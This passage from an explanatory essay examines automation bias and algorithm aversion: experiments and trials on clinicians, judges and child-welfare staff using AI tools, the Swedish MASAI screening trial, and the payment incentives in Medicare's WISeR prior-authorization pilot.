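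Users can encounter a tool's mistakes very rarely. About 6 in every 1,000 women who attend screening in Norway have cancer. If a hypothetical tool marked 90% of those cancers, a radiologist would see an unmarked cancer about once in 1,700 examinations, or once in 19 hours of reading at the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds per examination.

### The first answer on the screen

A person who checks the tool's answer may still not judge the case independently, because the first piece of information people see pulls their later judgements towards it. This effect is called anchoring, and in the rule it lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches a mistake.

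In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But the automation bias rate, which counted cases where an expert had been right alone and then accepted a wrong AI estimate, was about 7%. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own earlier one.

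Giving advice that much weight is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move an estimate halfway towards the advice of an independent, well-intentioned adviser, and that people in experiments usually move only about 30% of the way. It is a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since experts who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, would sometimes give different answers without any AI.

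The experts worked on half of the images under a time limit, and they relied more on the AI for those images. They did not switch from right to wrong answers more often, but when they did, they moved further from the truth. This matters for bail hearings and morning screening meetings, where time is short. However, Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results. In some, people relied on automation less when rushed, possibly because consulting a tool also takes time. A judge who can decide from the charge sheet in a minute might skip the score.

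Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. This confidence may come from seeing the tool's answer, so it is a poor sign that a user has checked that answer.

### Defaults and blame

The way an organisation handles disagreement with a tool can make people more likely to defer to it. The evidence for this is weaker than for effort or anchoring, and comes more from theory and interviews than from experiments.

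When a tool's recommendation is the default, people have to do extra work only if they disagree with it. If a supervisor has to write a justification or find a manager before closing a high-scoring report, they may see less point in checking the report at all, because disagreeing with the score would mean more work. The closest test of this is the data-labelling experiment, in which participants left more errors uncorrected when correcting them took extra effort. But they did not have to consult a manager or write an explanation, and professionals may mind those tasks more or less than extra clicks.

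Fear of blame can lead people to follow a tool even when they think it is probably wrong. Suppose a judge expects three times as much blame for a mistake made by overriding the tool as for one made by following it. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool is wrong, overriding it may be better for the defendant and the public. But overriding carries a 40% chance of three units of blame, or 1.2 on average, while following carries a 60% chance of one unit, or 0.6. A judge who wanted only to minimise expected blame would override the tool only when at least 75% sure that it was wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this kind of penalty. The size of such penalties in real courts is unknown, and a judge might fear blame for releasing someone much more than blame for disagreeing with a score.

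Interviews with child-welfare staff show how fear of blame might lead them to defer to a tool only when it rates a child as high risk. Snow (2021, *From satisficing to artificing*) interviewed 13 practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain about three decision tools. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement and five ignored it, with some overlap. Only one deferred to it. She said she would investigate immediately if the tool rated a child as high risk, even if she had seen no cause for concern in person.

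Snow suspects that this was caution more than faith in the tool, partly because nobody described closing a case against their own judgement because of a low score. That fits workers' incentives, since a worker who closed a worrying case because of a low score would have only the score to justify the decision if the child were hurt. The interviews can suggest this explanation but can't test it, because they covered only 13 people, some of whom had not yet used their tool in everyday work.

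Defaults and the threat of blame don't always make people defer, either. Snow cites a figure from Allegheny, where staff did not refer on 39% of the cases that the tool flagged for referral.

### People also reject good advice

By contrast, research on algorithm aversion has found that people can be reluctant to rely on a model's forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done. The model used the same information but predicted more accurately, with a correlation of 0.53 between its forecasts and the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts.

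Some participants made 15 practice forecasts with feedback, some saw the model's forecasts with feedback, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

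Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person after seeing mistakes. Seeing the model's results lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing the human forecaster's results lowered confidence in the forecaster in only one of four studies. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own. Professionals are more like the participants who could bet on their own forecasts, because the tool is meant to supplement their expertise. Their aversion to it could therefore be stronger than in many laboratory tasks.

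In these studies, people had to choose a single forecaster for all cases, whereas a judge or screener can follow a tool on one case and overrule it on the next. That freedom might make people less averse to the tool. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly.

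In some settings, aversion to a tool's advice may be a more common problem than deference to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw advice that could contradict them. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. However, the study could detect only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and not cases in which people overlook something because an AI failed to mention it.

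*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) helps explain how people can check an AI's advice too little and also follow it too little. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate to help them. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the checking rule would predict, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their judgements. They also trusted their own judgement too much, which was the larger problem. On the statements where the AI was most confident, they would have been right more often if they had just followed it.

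People may defer to a tool in some settings and avoid it in others partly because they don't always see its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer after every practice forecast. Judges and child-welfare workers seldom get such feedback, because they often can't observe what would have happened under another decision. They can use a tool for years without noticing its typical errors, then lose faith in it after one memorable failure. One of Snow's interviewees, who was among those who ignored the tool, had visited a school about a child it had flagged as high risk and learned there that the child had died.

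### The saving and the safeguard

An invented office with 1,000 cases illustrates what an organisation loses when its staff defer. A worker without a tool takes 20 minutes per case and gets 8% wrong. A worker who glances at the tool's answer and accepts it takes 5 minutes and gets 5% wrong. Checking the answer properly adds 12 minutes per case and catches 80% of the tool's mistakes.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Minutes per case | Total hours | Hours saved | Errors left |
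|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work without the tool | 20 | 333 | 0 | 80 |
| Glance at the tool | 5 | 83 | 250 | 50 |
| Check the tool fully | 17 | 283 | 50 | 10 |

Both ways of using the tool give the office fewer errors in less time than working without it. But the office can't both save 250 hours and have only 10 errors, because time spent checking reduces the time saved. If a manager buys the tool to save 250 hours and then cuts staff or raises caseloads to match, staff can still sign off each case but won't have time to review it.

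Requiring staff to check the tool's advice doesn't solve this unless they also get time to do it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can take up scarce time or become a formality. In the example, full checking takes 200 hours and prevents 40 errors, or five hours per error, which is easier to justify when the error is a missed cancer than when it is a misfiled form.

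The averages can also hide harm to particular people. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases belong to a subgroup in which the tool is wrong 12% of the time, perhaps because its training data contained few people like them. Its overall error rate is still 5%, so it is wrong in 3.25% of the other 800 cases. In both groups, workers without the tool get 8% of cases wrong, and a full check catches 80% of mistakes.

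| Invented example, errors left | Without the tool | Glance | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup, 200 cases | 16 | 24 | about 5 |
| Everyone else, 800 cases | 64 | 26 | about 5 |

Unchecked deference reduces errors from 80 to 50 overall but raises them from 16 to 24 in the subgroup of 200 cases. A worker who knows only the tool's 5% average error rate has no reason to be more careful with these cases. If the office knew that the tool did worse on this subgroup, it could check just those cases. That would take 40 of the 250 hours saved and prevent about 19 errors, leaving about 31 overall. Checking the subgroup takes roughly two hours per error prevented, compared with nearly eight for everyone else.

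Deferring to a tool is reasonable when the tool is more accurate than the user on that kind of case and the user has no relevant information that the tool lacks. People who override it under those conditions will usually make things worse, as participants in the fact-checking experiment did. Deferring can also be reasonable when a check would rarely catch a mistake, or when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* goes further, arguing that full automation often works best for rigid tasks with a low chance of system failure. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. The statements they used had known answers, so they could measure when the AI was accurate enough to decide alone.

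A child-welfare agency can't as easily justify relying on a glance at the score, even if the score is right more often than the screener. The score predicts foster care rather than harm, the screener may have heard something on the phone that isn't in any database, and a mistake can lead to a child's death.

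## Do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice, even on tasks they do every day. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions did not come from a real product, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

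| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Because the table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing correct advice, and only the rest comes from being misled.

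*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protects against automation bias. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about 91% lower odds of it. The residents in the study worked from written descriptions rather than images, and 20 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

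### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

A hospital might hope that doctors who understand an AI tool's weaknesses will catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources.

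Half of the doctors saw the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Doctors could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

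Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the main score covered more than the final diagnosis. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who did not know which advice a doctor had seen marked the answers.

Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues report a larger difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because they used a statistical model to adjust for other things that could affect the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group a little stronger than the other. When adjustment widens the gap, it is usually because the lower-scoring group had a slight advantage that hid part of the effect.

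The scores for the most likely diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to MedPath's record of the trial, a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so these scores are not the percentages of cases that doctors got right.

Both averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had no planted errors in either group. If the flawed advice did no harm in those three cases, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points there. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a doctor who spotted one planted error might have become suspicious of good advice too.

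Every participant had taken 20 hours of AI training, yet wrong advice still made their performance worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an extra safeguard on 72 AI-trained doctors.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

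Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. A doctor who reads a wrong test result or listens to a mistaken colleague will also tend to make a worse diagnosis, and that isn't automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so their trial can't show whether bad advice misleads doctors more when it comes from AI than when it comes from another source.

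Researchers could settle this by showing a third group of doctors the same planted errors but attributing the advice to an experienced colleague. If these doctors did as badly as those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the objection would be right. If they did better, the difference would be the part of the effect due to the machine. A fourth group, given no advice, would show separately whether doctors with flawed AI advice do worse than doctors with none.

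Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already compared the two labels in *Do as AI say* (2021). They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with a suggested diagnosis for every X-ray. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

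Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. A hospital that asks its staff how much they trust a tool may therefore learn little about whether they follow its advice.

About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis on both of the X-rays with wrong advice, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected both wrong suggestions. Some of the doctors who got both wrong might have done so anyway, since in two of the eight cases the problem was in a part of the chest where doctors often overlook disease. Nobody in the experiment worked without advice, so we can't tell how many of the errors the advice caused.

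Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI. The participants, who worked at hospitals in 13 US states, had to judge whether a patient's acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI, according to PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

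The two experiments suggest that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are largely right about the cause, but that wrong AI advice still does harm. A fault in a widely sold tool can mislead doctors in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the doctors who ask. Gaube and colleagues also note that doctors typically consult a colleague after reviewing the case themselves. Software can show its answer before they have started.

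### When the results contradict the tool

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice that a tool is wrong when they see how patients fare after treatment. In two online experiments, 223 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

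The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

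An average doctor treated about 27 "high" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and about 17 "low" patients, of whom 12 recovered. A doctor who remembered only the number of recoveries would conclude that the labels were right, even though dividing by the number treated would show that the recovery rate was the same. Following the labels also left about ten more of the imaginary patients untreated in the "low" group than in the "high" group, and roughly five of them would have recovered with the drug.

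The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. They left only about six or seven "high" patients untreated, which is too few for a reliable comparison. But they left about 19 "low" patients untreated and saw around 13 of them recover, which was good evidence that people got better without the drug.

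These doctors had less information than they would have in practice. They had no medical histories or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. As Vinas and colleagues note, most doctors learn to work within established classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. It was sensible to start by believing the labels, but most participants failed to revise that belief after 60 results.

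The experiments also fit the objection by Zwaan and her co-authors. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the task with members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern. In the first experiment with doctors, the amount of treatment they gave did not vary detectably with their general attitudes to AI or with how reliable they thought this AI was.

### Good advice that doctors did not use

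Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than they assumed.

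Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also found that doctors gained little from good advice. They gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases and let half of them use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

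More recent work has examined errors that a tool produced itself. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a dermatology assistant that answers questions and cites medical sources. Each of 46 doctors from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone, then again after reading CORA's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

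The cases where the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer differed in correctness show how well the doctors chose between them:

| | Doctor ended with the right answer | Doctor ended with a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 31 | 17 | 48 |

The doctors resisted wrong advice and took right advice at almost the same rate, about 64%. But CORA was usually the one that was right, so they got 61 decisions wrong by ignoring it and 17 wrong by following it. The same counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors did much better with CORA than without it, but they did not achieve complementarity, because CORA alone did better still.

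That doesn't mean a clinic should let CORA decide, because a multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer. A real patient may leave out an important symptom, and a doctor has to notice that.

Of the 17 losses, 15 came from the 23 cases in which doctors thought that at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer. In the 25 cases in which they thought none did, they gave up their own right answer only twice. A convincing citation may have misled them, but their opinions of the sources were not randomly assigned, so doctors who already found the answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously.

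### A Swedish trial with 105,934 women

Experiments like these measure decisions about cases that researchers chose. The MASAI trial in Sweden instead followed women through breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or screening with AI.

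In the AI group, software scored each examination for the risk of cancer and highlighted suspicious areas on the images. At least one radiologist read every examination, and a second also read those with high scores.

This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. If that figure counts readings, about 88% of examinations must have had one reader instead of two, which halves the work on each. At the Norwegian reading pace, the reduction saves about ten hours for every 1,000 women.

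The main question was whether the single readings missed more cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 and 93 cancers.

The MASAI trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than the old method. The researchers set the margin in advance at 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening passed because 18% is inside the margin, but the result does not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

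The result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it is not evidence that AI reduced them, because the confidence interval includes 1 (no difference). A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable is also a value judgement, because a health service would have to weigh the extra cancers against what radiologists could do with the time saved.

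Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity), so false alarms were no more common in the AI group. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), a statistically significant difference.

Together, the sensitivity and interval cancer figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, which fits the 29% increase that The ASCO Post gives. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening round, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Results from later rounds should help to distinguish the two.

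MASAI did not measure how often radiologists deferred to the software. They may have passed over some tumours because a score was low, as the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests, but any such harm was too small to push the rate of interval cancers past the trial's margin. The trial tested an accurate tool together with a radiologist for every woman and a second one for the riskiest cases, so it provides little evidence about a hospital that buys a weaker tool or drops the second reader altogether.

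### What happens when the tool is switched off

MASAI also does not show how working with AI affects a radiologist's own skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021.

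In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. That would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer people for every 1,000 patients.

A possible explanation is that doctors who got used to the AI's marks searched less carefully when there were none. That could be a lapse in concentration, which might disappear after a week of working unaided, rather than a loss of ability, which would take retraining.

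The study can't establish either explanation, because Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and had no similar centres that went without AI. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time. The doctors were experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who have never worked without AI. A stronger test would introduce the system at randomly chosen centres first and compare unaided colonoscopies there with those at centres that don't have it yet.

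Even if the decline is real, patients as a group might still gain from the AI, since most could be examined with it switched on. The decline would hurt patients examined when the software was down, or by a doctor who had moved to a hospital without it. It would also weaken the doctor's check on the AI, because a doctor who is worse at finding adenomas alone is worse at noticing the ones the AI has missed.

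### Planted errors and routine care

Researchers deliberately put far more errors into the advice than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in 30% of the 40 test mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used, and in a quarter of the X-rays in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. A lower rate could leave too few errors to study. If a tool were wrong once in 100 cases, 44 doctors with six cases each would see only two or three errors in total.

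But such experiments are a poor guide to whether a tool does more good than harm, because the advice in them is wrong so often. The dermatology study can illustrate this roughly. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 70.8% of the time, take right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong, and abandon a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the advice is wrong. Suppose also that the tool's mistakes are spread evenly across easy and hard cases, and that doctors respond to its advice in the same way whatever its error rate.

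| Tool's error rate | Wrong answers corrected, per 1,000 cases | Right answers abandoned, per 1,000 cases | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 125 | −31 |
| 30% | 131 | 75 | 56 |
| 10% | 169 | 25 | 144 |
| 2% | 184 | 5 | 179 |

If the doctors and their habits stay the same, the tool does harm at a 50% error rate and a great deal of good at 2%. The harm and good balance at an error rate of about 43%.

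The assumption that habits stay the same is weak, because people tend to check a more reliable tool less. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, warns of this effect in clinicians. In the extreme case, where doctors followed every wrong recommendation, they would abandon about 14 right answers per 1,000 cases at a 2% error rate, instead of 5. The tool would still do far more good than harm on average.

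Evidence from routine care is thin and mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used PreA with those of other doctors. A statistical classifier could do little better than chance at telling the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

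NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have had less to rewrite because the AI drafts read well, but they also seem to have let more mistakes through. The senior doctors caught these mistakes during a pilot, and they might read the notes less closely on an ordinary ward.

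## What happens when a tool is used to refuse payment for care?

The doctors in these experiments had no financial reason to prefer one answer to another, but a reviewer who decides whether an insurer will pay for a treatment may work for a company that earns more when the reviewer refuses. Insurers call this review prior authorization when it happens before the treatment. Private US insurers use it routinely, but traditional Medicare, the public programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, rarely did until 2026.

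On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS gave each state's reviews to a private technology company and encouraged the companies to use AI. The reviews cover more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF.

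CMS says it chose treatments with a history of fraud or overuse, some of which can injure patients who don't need them. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total. That figure includes payments with missing paperwork and is not an estimate of fraud.

### From request to refusal

A doctor's office sends the contractor a request with the patient's notes and billing codes. The contractor checks that the patient, doctor and treatment fall within the pilot. Its software and staff then compare the notes with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the notes meet the rules, the contractor approves the request. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is automatic approval "wherever possible".

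Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor can refuse a request only after one of its clinicians has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the coverage rules. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

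A doctor can also treat the patient without asking for approval first. Medicare then holds the claim while the contractor reviews the records, and the doctor might not be paid for the treatment.

The weak point is the clinician's confirmation. When the clinician opens the file, the software may already have found something missing from the notes, and the clinician's job is to confirm a proposed refusal. The guide sets no minimum time for this review and does not require clinicians to reach their own view before seeing the software's finding. A busy clinician could sign after reading the finding but not the notes.

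The contractors also employ the clinicians, according to a CMS fact sheet for doctors. Clinicians face few consequences for a wrong refusal unless someone audits it, so they have little incentive to check the software's finding. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that heavy workloads will lead clinicians to defer to the AI. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has published a study of how these reviewers work. Little is known about the software either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about it, but the first thousand or so pages, released in September, left important questions about the AI unanswered.

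### The payment formula

CMS pays a contractor nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, it pays

*B* × (1 − *D*) × 25% × *Q*.

*B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area for a visit involving the treatment, excluding the patient's share. *D* is a discount for savings Medicare was already making. It equals the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. *Q* is a quality multiplier, which depends on how accurate and prompt the contractor's decisions are.

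If the benchmark for an injection were $1,200 and the discount were 5% (both invented figures), the contractor's share of the saving would be $1,200 × 0.95 × 0.25, or $285, before the quality adjustment.

| Contractor's quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal (invented benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100% | 100% | $285.00 |
| 60 to 84% | 95% | $270.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $256.50 |

If the doctor treated the patient first, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount that Medicare would have paid on the actual claim.

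### Does the formula reward wrong refusals?

CMS argues that it has removed the incentive to refuse valid requests, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. CMS audits decisions, and inaccurate ones lower the contractor's quality score. It pays only once per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, and the contractor bears the cost of handling every resubmission. It doesn't pay for a refusal that the contractor later reverses, and it takes the money back if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. It can also withhold payments or remove a contractor from the pilot.

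Critics reply that the quality adjustment is too small. EFF points out that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10%. A contractor with the worst score would need only about 11% more refusals that stand (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11) to earn as much as it would with a perfect score. CMS's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot.

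The rules on resubmission and appeal are a more serious deterrent, but only if someone contests the refusal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusing a valid request for the injection costs the contractor $40 in clinician time, and that each successful resubmission costs it another $60. If doctors get half of these wrong refusals reversed, the contractor earns an average of $142.50 per refusal and spends $70, so it is $72.50 better off than if it had approved the request. It loses money only if doctors get more than about 71% of its wrong refusals reversed.

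That sum leaves out audits and the threat of removal, which could matter far more than the multiplier because a contractor removed from its state loses all its future payments. Whether the incentive remains therefore depends mostly on how many wrong refusals CMS finds and how severely it responds. Outsiders can't judge either yet. The Medicare Rights Center complains in *Medicare Rights Urges Congress to Protect Beneficiary Access to Care* that it isn't clear whether CMS will publish its audit results, or even the rates of refusal and resubmission.

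CMS could have avoided the problem by paying for the review work. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS already does this with the regional companies that process ordinary Medicare claims.

### What the Texas figures can show

In Texas, the contractor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to The Washington Post. Of every 100 requests, then, about 38 were not approved at first, and physicians later approved about 22 of those, or 58%. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cautions that the figures cover a short period in one state.

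*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the 62% as the AI's decisions and the 84% as the result of human review. If that is right, the physicians disagreed with the software in most of the cases it flagged, which may be evidence that they weren't rubber-stamping its decisions.

But CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal before the contractor issues it. If the 62% counts decisions that the contractor had already issued, a clinician had signed all 38 refusals, and most were overturned on a second review. The first clinicians may have deferred to the software, or the doctors may have left out documents that they sent the second time. So the 58% could mean that human review worked well or that the first round hardly worked.

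Even on the kinder reading, the figures don't give a rate of over-reliance, because nobody has reported how many of the 38 requests the software was wrong about. Physicians followed none of its mistakes if it was wrong only about the 22 requests they approved, but they followed 16 of 38 (42%) if all the requests were valid. An independent panel would have to re-read a sample of the files, including the 16 requests that stayed refused, to find out how many the software got wrong.

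The other early numbers are also hard to interpret. Records EFF obtained show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS shortly before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until it had finished building its software. A state's approval rate in early 2026 could therefore depend as much on whether the contractor's software was finished as on the patients.

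### Delays, fewer treatments and a failed repeal

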